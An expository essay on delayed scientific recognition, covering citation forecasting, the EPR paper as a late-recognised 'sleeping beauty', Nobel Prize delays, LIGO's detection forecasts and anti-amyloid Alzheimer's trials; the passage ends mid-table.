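Reia and Fontanari found no significant difference in citations between the classes at year two. By year ten the typical slow riser was ahead of the other classes, and by year fifty far ahead. About 60% of the slow risers were among the most-cited tenth of the whole sample, so this small class supplied almost half of that tenth, roughly 220 of its 467 papers. Nobody could have picked them out at year two, because the shape of a citation curve is known only when it is complete.

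They then gave several forecasting methods ten years of data and compared the forecasts with the counts at year fifty. The model of Wang, Song and Barabási did very well on the early-burst and fast classes, which make up 71.5% of the sample. For the slow risers it was still the best method, but its average error was about 40%. A paper that ended with 400 citations might get a forecast of 240 or 560. That would be accurate enough to distinguish it from a paper with 50 citations, but not to rank it against other leading papers.

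This test also bears on the earlier dispute, because one of the methods assumed that a paper would get no more citations after year ten. That assumption gave the best forecasts for the early-burst papers, which made up more than a third of the sample, but the model was clearly better for the other three classes. So the simple forecast works for papers whose citations have nearly stopped, which are not the papers a committee most wants to find.

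Reia and Fontanari conclude that early citation counts are essentially worthless for evaluating papers or people. This goes further than their evidence, since early citations predicted how most papers would do, though they failed for the slow risers. A ten-year record can help a hiring committee avoid someone whose work will fade, but it is much less useful for finding the next outstanding physicist, and a two-year count is almost useless for that.

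Both studies may also overstate how useful early citation counts are, because they included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years. In Reia and Fontanari's study, about a fifth of the papers the journals published met that threshold. The samples therefore exclude most papers that physicists ignored at first and took up decades later.

### What else a citation count credits

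A physicist whose paper has 422 citations after thirty years may not be able to tell from that count whether she chose her topic well. The model combines everything that makes one paper more successful than another into a single quantity, its fitness λ. Wang and colleagues say that fitness reflects how the community responded, and that they don't try to measure a paper's intrinsic value. Golosovsky and Solomon (2018), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, use a similar quantity and expect it to depend on the quality of the paper, the journal and the popularity of the field. A paper on a mediocre topic in a popular field could therefore have the same fitness as a paper on an excellent topic in a quiet field.

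The journal seems to matter most early on. Wang and colleagues compared papers with a fitness of about 1 from *Cell*, the general science journal *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. Two to four years after publication, the *Cell* papers had slightly more citations and the *Physical Review B* papers had fewer, but by year twenty the differences had almost disappeared. When they instead chose papers from the same journals with five to nine citations at year two, the citation counts diverged over time. The first comparison is partly circular, because fitness is estimated from citations, but it suggests that publishing in a famous journal brings some citations sooner and adds few in the long run.

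Existing visibility has a longer-lasting effect. Authors often find a few papers by searching and then find others in those papers' reference lists. Golosovsky and Solomon call a reference indirect if another paper on the same list also cites it. In their model, about 65% of the references in a typical physics paper are indirect. Not all of these are copied from other papers' lists, since an author may already know a classic paper.

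Their measurements do show how visibility builds on itself, though. They traced the papers that cited 37 articles from *Physical Review B*, and then the papers that cited those. A new paper that cites two works citing the original article is about four times as likely to cite the original as a paper that cites only one, and a paper that cites three is about nine times as likely. Early citations thus give later authors more ways to find a paper, and a lucky start can bring rewards for years.

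Publicity can provide such a start. *The Science of Impact* describes a study of medical papers in which those covered by the *New York Times* received 72.8% more citations in their first year than those it didn't cover. During a twelve-week strike in 1978, the staff went on selecting papers for an edition that never went on sale, and those papers were cited no more than the rest. The extra citations therefore came from the coverage, not from reporters picking better papers. The result covers only medicine and the first year, so it may not apply to physics papers after thirty years.

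An author's reputation is harder to separate from the quality of her work, since good scientists tend to become famous. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang studied scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment in American biomedicine. They compared citations to articles these scientists had published before the appointment with citations to similar articles by other scientists. The appointment could not have improved articles already in print, so any extra citations must have come from the scientists' new status.

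The articles gained only a few extra citations, and only for a short time. The gain was larger when an article's quality was less certain and when the scientist had been less well known. This suggests that reputation alone doesn't create most of a successful record, which is fairly good news for anyone who wants to learn from citations. But the study measured a single step up in status, when all these scientists were already successful. It can't show what an entire career at a famous university adds, or how much a well-known name helps a paper in its first months, when few people have read it.

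Early citation counts can also undervalue the most original choices. *The Science of Impact* reports that papers drawing on unusual combinations of earlier work are more likely to end up in the top 1% of their field, but take longer to start collecting citations. They also fail more often. A young physicist who tries one such project and one conventional project will probably see the conventional one do better at first. If she judges them by their two-year counts, she will learn to avoid the kind of risk that sometimes produces an exceptional paper.

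### Using averages, and the cost of waiting

The best defence of citations is that they can help compare research directions even when they are unreliable for individual papers. If one direction leads to more useful work than another, its papers should attract more citations on average, and much of the luck cancels out over many papers. Suppose papers in one direction typically collect 20% more citations than papers in another, but individual papers in each often differ from the typical one by a factor of 2.7 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Someone who compares one paper from each will pick the better direction only about 55% of the time, but comparing a hundred from each raises this to about 90%.

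A physicist has too few results of her own to average over, but a funder can average over many papers, as can researchers who train an AI system on citation records. Averaging doesn't remove an advantage shared by all the papers in one research direction, however. If the weaker of two directions happens to be popular with famous laboratories, and this raises all its citation counts by 20%, the two will look the same no matter how many papers the funder or researchers compare.

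Waiting for citation records to settle can also mean missing important work while it still has few citations. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (Liu, Kunal and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 30 million papers and compared how often each paper's references had been cited when the paper appeared with how often they had been cited thirty years after their own publication. The most successful papers tended to build on work that would become important but had few citations at the time. Papers that eventually received 60 or more citations had typically drawn on work that averaged no more than four when they appeared.

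Liu and colleagues use these counts to calculate what they call a paper's capacity. If its references averaged 4 citations when it came out and 100 in the long run, its capacity is 1 − 4/100, or 0.96. About 15 in 100 papers with a capacity above 0.9 reached the top 5% by citations, compared with about 4 in 100 of those with a capacity below 0.6. Being early may not fully explain the difference, because researchers who recognise a promising idea before others may also be better at developing it.

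Nobody can calculate capacity when choosing a project, because it depends on citations that don't exist yet. A physicist who comes across a two-year-old paper with four citations has to judge it by reading it. If she waits ten years, its citation count will be a much better guide to whether it was worth building on, but other people will probably have done the most valuable work by then.

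## The Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper: recognition after some sixty years

Most papers' citation counts settle within thirty years, but a few papers collect most of their citations after that. One is the EPR paper, which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published in *Physical Review* in May 1935. By one measure, its citations took off in 1994, 59 years after publication. A paper that is cited little for years and then heavily is known as a *sleeping beauty*.

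### What the paper argued

The Institute for Advanced Study's *The Advent and Fallout of EPR* quotes the physicist Asher Peres, a former student of Rosen's, on how the paper began. Over afternoon tea, Rosen mentioned a puzzle about particles that have interacted and then separated. Einstein saw at once that it mattered for his long dispute with Niels Bohr over the meaning of quantum mechanics. Podolsky joined the conversation and later proposed an article.

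Quantum mechanics never gives a particle both an exact position and an exact momentum at once. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen asked whether the particle really lacks one of them or the theory leaves something out. They imagined two particles whose positions and momenta remain linked after they have moved far apart. A physicist who measures the first particle's position can predict the second's position with certainty. If she measures the first particle's momentum instead, she can predict the second's momentum.

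They then proposed a test for what is real. If we can predict a quantity's value with certainty without disturbing the system, "there exists an element of reality corresponding to that quantity" (quoted in Ptak, 2014). They assumed that measuring the first particle cannot disturb the distant second one. They concluded that the second particle must have had both a position and a momentum all along, and that quantum mechanics is therefore incomplete.

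Leading physicists noticed the paper immediately. Bohr published a reply within months, and Erwin Schrödinger named the link between the particles it described "entanglement" the same year, as Galileo Unbound's *A Short History of Quantum Entanglement* recounts. But the argument didn't change any calculation or suggest any experiment that physicists could do at the time, which is probably why so few of them cited it.

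### Bell's theorem and the experiments

In 1964 John Bell found a way to test the assumption behind the argument. In a simplified version of his test, the two photons of a pair fly to separate laboratories. Each laboratory sets a filter to one of three angles, 60 degrees apart, and records whether its photon passes. Whenever both filters are at the same angle, the results agree.

If the photons cannot influence each other, each pair must have a fixed result for each of the three angles from the start, such as "pass, pass, stop". With three angles and only two possible results, at least two of the results must be the same. When two laboratories choose different angles at random, their results should therefore match at least one time in three, but quantum mechanics predicts one time in four.

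Bell's paper was also slow to gain recognition, with fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years (Garisto, 2022). Many physicists dismissed its implications even after it became better known. In a 1976 talk, *Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Experiments*, Bell asked how he could interest particle physicists in philosophy and praised the "courageous experimenters" who were testing it.

John Clauser and Stuart Freedman had done the first such experiment in 1972, and Alain Aspect's group did more convincing ones in the early 1980s. These experiments made the EPR paper important, and their results agreed with quantum mechanics. As the encyclopedia entry *EPR paradox* explains, physicists generally take this agreement to mean that the assumptions Bell shared with Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen don't hold, which counts against the paper's reasoning.

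In the early 1990s, physicists worked out how to use entanglement to share secret keys and to transfer the state of one particle to another. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, which would break widely used codes. Entanglement now had possible practical uses, and papers about it multiplied. The EPR paper is now Einstein's most-cited article. Physics World reported more than 2,000 citations for it, well ahead of his 1905 paper on special relativity.

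Einstein died in 1955, nine years before Bell's paper, and Podolsky died in 1966, before anyone had tested Bell's result experimentally. Rosen lived until December 1995. Bell died in 1990, before the boom in quantum information and the 2022 Nobel Prize, which Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger received for experiments with entangled photons.

### Measuring how late a paper's recognition came

The date of 1994 comes from Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on an arbitrary choice of how few citations count as "little cited" or how many years count as "late". They plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year. For each year up to the best one, they take the gap between the line and the actual count, and divide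 it by the actual count, or by 1 if nobody cited the paper that year. The sum is the *beauty coefficient*, B:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for t from 0 to t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations the paper receives at age t, t_m is its age in the year it receives the most citations, and ℓ_t is the height of the line at age t. The table shows four invented papers.

| Yearly citations | Height of the line | B |
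|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 |
| 0, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0, 8 | 0 |

Even a few early citations lower B considerably, as the third paper shows. The fourth paper has a more ordinary history, in which citations peaked early and then declined, and B does not count citations after the peak.

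The *awakening time* is the year in which the count is furthest from the line. For the second paper the gaps are 2, 4 and 6, so it awakens at age three, the last quiet year before the jump. Similarly, 1994 marks roughly the end of the EPR paper's quiet period, not a year when physicists suddenly found it. The awakening time also depends on when the data end, which was 2011. If a paper's citations were still rising then, a later study could draw the line to a higher peak and date the awakening later.

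The EPR paper has a B of 2,258. A paper with no citations for 59 years and 77 in its sixtieth would score about the same.

Some of any such rise happens because science has grown. Physics Today's *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* reports that the number of articles in the *Physical Review* journals doubled about every 15 years after World War II. If a 1935 paper received at least one citation in its first year, and its yearly citations grew at that rate until 2011, its B would be about 120. Growth on that scale therefore explains only a small part of the EPR paper's score.

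### Common or rare?

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers in the natural and social sciences, each with at least one citation. Most papers have low values, but the values continue up to 11,600 with no gap separating sleeping beauties from the rest. Chance doesn't seem to produce the high values. When Ke and colleagues randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, the highest B was only 30.

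The EPR paper ranked fourteenth. A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces ranked first, and it awoke in 2002. In the top fifteen, the median wait between publication and awakening was 67 years, and even the shortest, 46 years, was longer than a forty-year career. B is higher for papers with longer waits, so these papers are not typical even of papers recognized late.

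The most extreme sleeping beauties usually owe their late success to another field. About 80% of the thousand papers with the highest B received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their discipline. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphitic oxide. Its citations rose sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists had isolated graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon that chemists can make from that oxide. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small social group split in two, and some thirty years later network scientists began using it as a standard test for their methods. The EPR paper is less typical, because it also ranks near the top when only citations from the American Physical Society's journals are counted.

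Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are far from exceptional. Anthony van Raan, who named them in 2004, gets much smaller numbers because he sets thresholds. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) counts a medical paper as a sleeping beauty if it averages at most one citation a year for its first five years and at least five a year for the next five. Among papers from 1980 to 2007, 5,247 met both conditions and another 4,281,407 met only the first, so about one in a thousand papers with few early citations went on to reach the second threshold.

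The number of papers counted as awakened depends heavily on the thresholds. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) starts with 1,035,533 physics papers that had averaged no more than one citation a year for ten years. If "awake" means at least five citations a year over the following decade, 389 of them awoke. The number falls to 41 at ten citations a year, seven at twenty, and zero at fifty.

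Ke and colleagues are right that the EPR paper doesn't differ in kind from other papers, and van Raan is also right that few papers come anywhere near it. People's heights also vary continuously, yet few people are over two metres tall. Van Raan himself describes a continuous range from mild to extreme cases. His method could not have found the EPR paper, because his data start in 1980. The longest sleep that he and Winnink looked for was thirty years.

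The late recognition of the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper offers little hope to a researcher whose paper has few citations after five years. In the medical data, the odds are about 800 to 1 against such a paper awakening in the next five years, and they worsen the longer it goes with few citations. In the most recent data, the number of papers that awaken falls with roughly the cube of the time they have slept, so about an eighth as many awaken after twice the time.

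### Whether the best choices wait longest

Lists of sleeping beauties include only papers that were recognized late, so they cannot show whether good choices generally take longer to be recognized. A fairer test starts with something measurable on the day of publication and follows all the papers forward. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) applied this test to novelty. It measured a paper's novelty by counting the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair adds 1 minus the two journals' similarity to the paper's score, so a pair with a similarity of 0.8 adds 0.2 and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 adds 0.9.

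One of their examples is a 2001 paper by Peter Klein and colleagues on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Klein's group found that the drug blocks an enzyme involved in switching genes off, which led other researchers to study it as a cancer drug. The paper cites 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, and nine of these pairs were new.

The three economists also described their results in a VoxEU column, based on an earlier version of the study that covered 1,056,936 papers from 2001. Only 11% of those papers contained any new pair. A paper counted as highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field. After fourteen years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% than comparable conventional papers, or roughly 14 chances in a thousand instead of 10. Their citation counts also varied more, with more failures as well as more big successes.

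With citation windows shorter than three years, the highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited. From the fourth year, they were more likely to be. Moderately novel papers did worse than conventional ones in any window shorter than five years and were clearly ahead only after nine. Novel papers were highly cited only outside their own fields, and the highly novel ones appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower.

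To exclude trivial combinations, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan count a new pair only if some later paper uses it again within three years. This probably makes novelty look more successful than it is, because it removes new combinations that nobody followed up, presumably including many of the worst failures. The researchers checked whether their main results depended on this choice, but the 40% is best read as applying to new combinations that someone found useful.

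They measured a delay of years, not decades, and novelty isn't the same as quality, so the study doesn't show that the best choices take longest to be recognized. Some excellent choices are recognized quickly. For example, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier received a Nobel Prize in 2020, eight years after they developed the CRISPR method of editing genes.

### The lengthening wait for a Nobel Prize

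An eight-year delay is now unusual. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) compared the year of each prize with the year the laureate published the discovery.

| Field | Prizes within 10 years, before 1940 | Prizes within 10 years, after 1985 | Prizes after more than 20 years, before 1940 | Prizes after more than 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
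| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

A September 2023 analysis in Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* found that the average wait over the previous decade was 30 years in chemistry, the longest of the three science prizes, and 26 in medicine, the shortest. Becattini and colleagues projected that the average age of physics and chemistry laureates would exceed the average lifespan by the end of this century. That can't happen while the rules forbid posthumous prizes, so the projection mainly shows how steep the trend has been.

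Researchers disagree about the cause. Becattini and colleagues suspect that major discoveries in fundamental science have become rarer, so the committees have to look further back. Yian Yin of Cornell University suggests that there may instead be too many discoveries for the number of prizes. If Yin is right, discoveries spend much of the wait in a queue, and the length of the wait is weak evidence of when scientists learn that a discovery is good.

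### Knowing before the prize comes

Citations and prizes record when other people recognised a result, but its authors may have known for years that it was right. A chemist who makes a new compound, for example, doesn't need a prize to know that it exists. If authors generally know early, the delays described so far matter for salaries and reputations but much less for learning.

Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, lets us check this for physics. He went through the prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found 33 that honoured the discovery of a new kind of thing or a new property. In 19 of these, someone observed something surprising and an explanation followed, with a median gap of one year. The prize came a median of 15.5 years after the explanation. Most of these physicists knew what they had found long before the prize, so here the objection is right.

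In the other 14 cases, theorists predicted something first. The median wait for the observation was 38 years (the mean was 27), and the prize followed a median of seven years later. Peter Higgs published his prediction of a new particle in 1964, experimenters found it in 2012, and he shared the prize in 2013, so almost all of his wait was for evidence rather than recognition. The sample is small and probably understates the problem, because it excludes theorists whose predictions failed and those who died before the evidence came.

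For the EPR paper, the answer depends on what its authors wanted to know.

| Question | What helped to answer it | When | Authors still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions? | Argument among physicists | From 1935 | All three |
| Is the assumption about distant particles true? | Experiments based on Bell's theorem | 1972 to the early 1980s | Rosen |
| Was the problem worth taking up? | The growth of quantum information | The 1990s | Rosen, until 1995 |

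Einstein could check his own reasoning within weeks, but he could not find out whether its main assumption was true or whether anybody would ever build on his work. A correct result can lead nowhere, so an author who knows her result is correct still doesn't know whether she chose her problem well.

### Who learns from a verdict this late

If recognition takes 59 years, a researcher's forty-year career ends before she learns whether even her first choice of problem was a good one. Rosen was 85 in 1994 and was not going to choose his next research direction differently, so only other people could use any lessons from the EPR paper's success to choose problems.

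Researchers can't easily tell what to learn from the EPR paper's eventual recognition. A young physicist who read its history in 1995 might have decided to look for contradictions in accepted theories, to work on questions that nobody can yet test, or to discuss ideas with eminent colleagues. The paper's main assumption failed, but its question succeeded because Bell made it testable, others built better lasers and detectors, and computer scientists found a use for the answer. Because so many factors contributed, the recognition supports each of these lessons about equally well. Earlier feedback was more misleading. Anyone who used citation counts from the 1950s to teach a student or a computer program how to choose research problems would probably have presented the EPR paper as a minor one.

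Studying many cases helps only if they include the failures. Several of the fifteen papers with the highest B describe general-purpose methods, such as a way to estimate the size of tiny crystals or the margin of error of a proportion. But the list leaves out the methods from the same decades that nobody ever used, so it can't show that a researcher who wants to be useful in sixty years should invent a method. To find out whether methods do better, someone would have to take a random sample of papers from, say, the 1930s, sort them by their authors' aims, and compare how each group fared. Even then, the answer might not hold for choices made today.

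## Two projects that took decades: gravitational waves and the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease

Some researchers spend decades working towards a single result, unlike Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who had no joint project to run while they waited for the verdict on their 1935 paper. Funders of these long projects must decide every few years whether to keep paying. Both researchers and funders need early signals that are good enough to justify continuing a sound project and stopping a bad one. Physicists searching for gravitational waves had such a signal during the 43 years between the first detailed design and the first detection. Researchers have also run patient trials for about 25 years to test the theory that a protein called amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease. Their main early signal was much weaker, and they still disagree about whether the theory is right.

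### Forty-three years to a detection

Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at MIT, worked out in detail how to detect them with a laser. The light splits into two beams, which travel down two long arms at right angles, reflect off mirrors and recombine. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes the brightness of the recombined light. Weiss also listed what else could shake the mirrors or disturb the light, and estimated the size of each effect.

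His design led to LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which has one detector in Washington State and one in Louisiana.

| Year | Step | Years since Weiss's design |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Weiss describes the detector and estimates its main sources of noise | 0 |
| 1983 | Physicists at MIT and Caltech give the US National Science Foundation a study of a kilometre-scale version | 11 |
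| 1990 | The foundation's board approves construction | 18 |
| 2002 | LIGO starts its first search | 30 |
| 2007 | LIGO completes two years at its planned sensitivity without a detection | 35 |
| 2010 | The team switches the detectors off to install better ones | 38 |
| 2015 | The upgraded detectors record a gravitational wave | 43 |

On 14 September 2015 both LIGO detectors picked up the same signal. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016) traced it to the merger of two black holes, 36 and 29 times as heavy as the Sun, more than a billion light-years away. The wave changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹, which over a four-kilometre arm is roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Random noise would produce such a match less than once in 203,000 years, so hardly anyone doubted that LIGO had detected a wave.

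### How sensitivity predicted the number of detections

LIGO searched for gravitational waves from 2002 to 2010 and found none. Its physicists could calculate how many detections to expect, so they had good reason not to conclude that they had chosen a bad project.

A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance it has travelled. If engineers halve a detector's noise, it can pick up the same event from twice as far away. It then covers eight times the volume of space and, over large distances, about eight times as many galaxies. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences*, wrote the expected number of detections per year as

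N = R × N_G

where R is the yearly number of mergers in a typical galaxy and N_G is the number of galaxies within reach. For pairs of neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars, they thought the likeliest value of R was 100 mergers per million years in a galaxy like ours. The original detectors could reach about 150 such galaxies. That gives 150 × 100/1,000,000 = 0.015 detections a year, or about 0.02 in their rounded figures.

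The table gives their forecasts for neutron-star mergers with LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. The number of galaxies for the upgraded detectors follows from the increase in volume.

| Detectors | Greatest reach, in millions of light-years | Galaxies within reach | Pessimistic forecast per year | Likely forecast per year | Optimistic forecast per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 108 | about 150 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
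| Upgraded | 1,450 | about 370,000 | 0.4 | 40 | 400 |

A two-year search with the original detectors had about a 4% chance of finding a neutron-star merger under the likely forecast, and a 33% chance under the optimistic one. So if the physicists found nothing, they would learn very little about whether they had chosen the right direction. But they could check whether the detectors were as sensitive as their designers had promised, and by 2007 they had two years of data at that sensitivity.

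The upgrade was a much better test. Under the pessimistic forecast, the new detectors would find one merger every two and a half years, so the chance of finding none in ten years at full sensitivity was about 2%. If they had found none, physicists would have had to conclude that something was badly wrong with either the detectors or their understanding of the stars.

Measuring the noise gave the team N_G, but R had to come from astronomy. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a neutron star in orbit around another. Over the following years astronomers watched the orbit shrink at the rate Einstein's theory predicts for a pair losing energy to gravitational waves. LIGO's physicists therefore had strong evidence that the waves existed and that such pairs eventually merge, but they didn't know how often. The plausible values of R for neutron stars ranged from 1 to 1,000 per million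 years.

The estimates for black holes were even less certain, yet the first detection came from black holes. Abadie and colleagues had based their forecast on black holes ten times as heavy as the Sun. The pair that LIGO found was about three times heavier, which made it detectable from further away, and LIGO found it before the detectors had reached their full planned sensitivity. Neutron-star mergers were rarer than the likely forecast suggested, and the upgraded detectors confirmed only two in their first three observing runs. The physicists knew the range of their detectors much better than they knew what they would find within it. *Compact Binary Coalescences in the Band of Ground-based Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2009) said the first detections were probably "only a few years away", and the first came six years later.

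Sensitivity would have been a poor guide without the evidence from Hulse and Taylor's pair. In the early 1980s, physicists in Japan built a detector called Kamiokande to look for proton decay, which several theories had predicted. Its successors became far more sensitive, as planned, but nobody has yet seen a proton decay. If protons never decay, R is zero, and no improvement in the detector will lead to a detection.

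### Finding the part at fault

LIGO's engineers could also work out which part of a detector was limiting its sensitivity. When noise sources are independent, the square of the total noise is the sum of their squares. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the laser contributes 6, ground vibration 3 and heat in the mirrors 2. The total is √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. Halving the laser noise lowers the total to about 4.7, which increases expected detections by a factor of 3.3. Eliminating the heat noise lowers the total only to 6.7, which increases expected detections by about 14%.

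An engineer can predict both results and check them soon after making the change. Noise sources come close to the independence that Minsky thought necessary for dividing up credit. They aren't completely independent. A more powerful laser reduces one kind of noise but adds another by pushing harder on the mirrors, though engineers can calculate that effect too.

The team also practised recognising a wave. In September 2010 a few members secretly moved the mirrors to imitate one. The others analysed the signal for about six months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning that it was a test. So five years before a real wave arrived, they had found out whether their methods could identify one.

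### The amyloid hypothesis and its trials

In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that Alzheimer's disease begins when amyloid-β, a protein fragment, builds up in the brain and forms clumps called plaques between the cells. They argued that this buildup leads to the other damage, including tangles of a second protein, tau, inside the cells, and eventually to cell death and dementia.

The amyloid hypothesis had good evidence from genetics. Some families carry mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and their members develop Alzheimer's unusually early. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of this gene, and nearly all of them have plaques by middle age. According to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease*, the hypothesis has been the leading theory in Alzheimer's drug development for thirty years.

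The table lists the main trials. Most of the drugs are antibodies, which attach to amyloid and help the body clear it. The first entry is a vaccine that made patients produce their own antibodies. "Early" means mild memory problems or mild dementia.

| Year of result | Drug | Participants | Stage of disease | Planned treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | AN1792 (vaccine) | 372 | Mild to moderate | Stopped early | Brain inflammation in 18 people |
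| 2012 | Bapineuzumab | 2,452 in two trials | Mild to moderate | 18 months | No benefit |
| 2012 | Solanezumab | 2,052 in two trials | Mild to moderate | 18 months | No benefit on the main measures |
| 2016 | Solanezumab | 2,129 | Mild | 18 months | Difference too small to exclude chance |
| 2019 | Aducanumab | 3,285 in two trials | Early | 18 months | Slower decline at the high dose in one trial, none in the other |
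| 2022 | Lecanemab | 1,795 | Early | 18 months | Decline 27% slower |
| 2022 | Gantenerumab | 1,965 in two trials | Early | 27 months | Differences too small to exclude chance |
| 2023 | Solanezumab | 1,169 | No symptoms yet | 4.6 years | No benefit |
| 2023 | Donanemab | 1,736 | Early | 18 months | Decline about a third slower in people with less tau |

Eli Lilly kept testing solanezumab after 2012 because patients with mild disease seemed to do better than the rest. Scans also showed that some patients diagnosed with mild Alzheimer's had no amyloid in their brains, so the drug could not have helped them. Lilly next tested the drug only in patients with mild disease and confirmed amyloid, but still found no clear benefit. In the last trial, A4, researchers treated people who had amyloid but no symptoms.

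*Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules* recounts how Biogen, the manufacturer of aducanumab, stopped both large trials of the drug in 2019 because they looked certain to fail. A few months later, the company reanalysed the data and reported that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, EMERGE, but not in the other, ENGAGE. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed plaque, even though ten members of the FDA's advisory committee had voted against it, one was uncertain and nobody was in favour. Few doctors prescribed it, and Biogen withdrew it in 2024.

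Lecanemab produced the first clear success in a large trial. Doctors scored patients on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, on which higher scores are worse. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on average and those on placebo by 1.66. The difference of 0.45 points is 27% of the placebo group's decline. If patients decline steadily, someone who takes the drug for 18 months ends up where she would have been after about 13 months without it.

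Eli Lilly (2023) reported that donanemab slowed decline by 35%. After a year, 47% of people taking it had not worsened on the 18-point scale, compared with 29% on placebo. Alzforum's *And Then There Were Three* noted that people with fewer tau tangles benefited most, and that researchers attributed two deaths in the trial to the drug's side effects in the brain.

### Do the drugs vindicate the hypothesis?

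Supporters can point to two antibodies that attach to different forms of amyloid and that both slowed the disease. Most of the earlier failed drugs removed little plaque. Supporters also argue that the benefit grows with time, and *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports increasing benefit over three years.

That longer comparison is weaker than the original trial because everyone in the extension eventually received the drug, so Lilly had to compare them with untreated people from a separate study (American Pharmaceutical Review, *Extended Phase III Trial of Alzheimer's Drug Showed Growing Benefit*). People who volunteer for a drug trial may differ from those in the other study in ways that affect how fast they decline. Lilly seems to take this problem seriously. Its *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026)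 announced a talk by one of its scientists on how to make such comparisons.

The best-known case against the drugs comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its 2026 review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, covers 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The reviewers called the effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months "trivial". They also found that 119 in every 1,000 people on the drugs developed brain swelling, compared with 12 on placebo. They advised researchers to look for other ways to treat the disease.

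HealthDay reports a pooled effect of 0.12 standard deviations on the 18-point scale. If changes in score follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on one of the drugs would do better than a randomly chosen patient on placebo about 53% of the time.

Critics objected to pooling the 17 trials. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) counted 15 of them as tests of drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Averaging all 17 can hide a real effect. If the trials were all the same size, and two found a benefit of 0.5 points while the other 15 found none, the average benefit would be 0.06 points. The critics are right that such an average can't show whether removing most of the plaque helps.

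But lecanemab's benefit was also small, averaging less than half a point on an 18-point scale. Researchers often take one to two points as the smallest change that matters to an individual patient. Some people may have benefited more than the average, and a small yearly benefit might add up, but no randomised trial has lasted long enough to show that it does.

The disagreement is partly about which hypothesis is being tested. Two drugs that remove amyloid slow the decline, so it is now hard to argue that amyloid plays no part in causing the disease. But Hardy and Higgins made the stronger claim that amyloid drives everything else, and the trials don't show that. Some supporters have moved to a weaker claim. In Genentech (2026), Levi Garraway, chief medical officer of the drug company Roche, calls amyloid clearance "a vital foundation" but says that halting the disease will take several complementary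 strategies.

### One failure, four explanations

When solanezumab failed in 2012, an Alzheimer's researcher could explain it in at least four ways:

- Amyloid doesn't cause the disease.
- Amyloid does cause it, but the drug attached to the wrong form. Solanezumab binds single dissolved molecules. Lecanemab, by contrast, binds small clumps called protofibrils, and donanemab binds plaque, as *Rethinking Alzheimer's Disease Therapy* describes.
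- The dose was too low.
- The treatment came too late, after amyloid had already set off damage that continues without it.

She would want to continue the research if any explanation except the first were correct. The result of the 2012 trials fitted all four, so it did not show which was correct. To distinguish any two, researchers had to run a trial for which they predicted different results. The table shows such a trial for each pair.

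| Explanations to separate | Trial | How it could separate them | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause, or wrong form | Clarity AD (lecanemab) | A drug for another form works only if amyloid matters | 2019–2022 | Small benefit, which favours wrong form |
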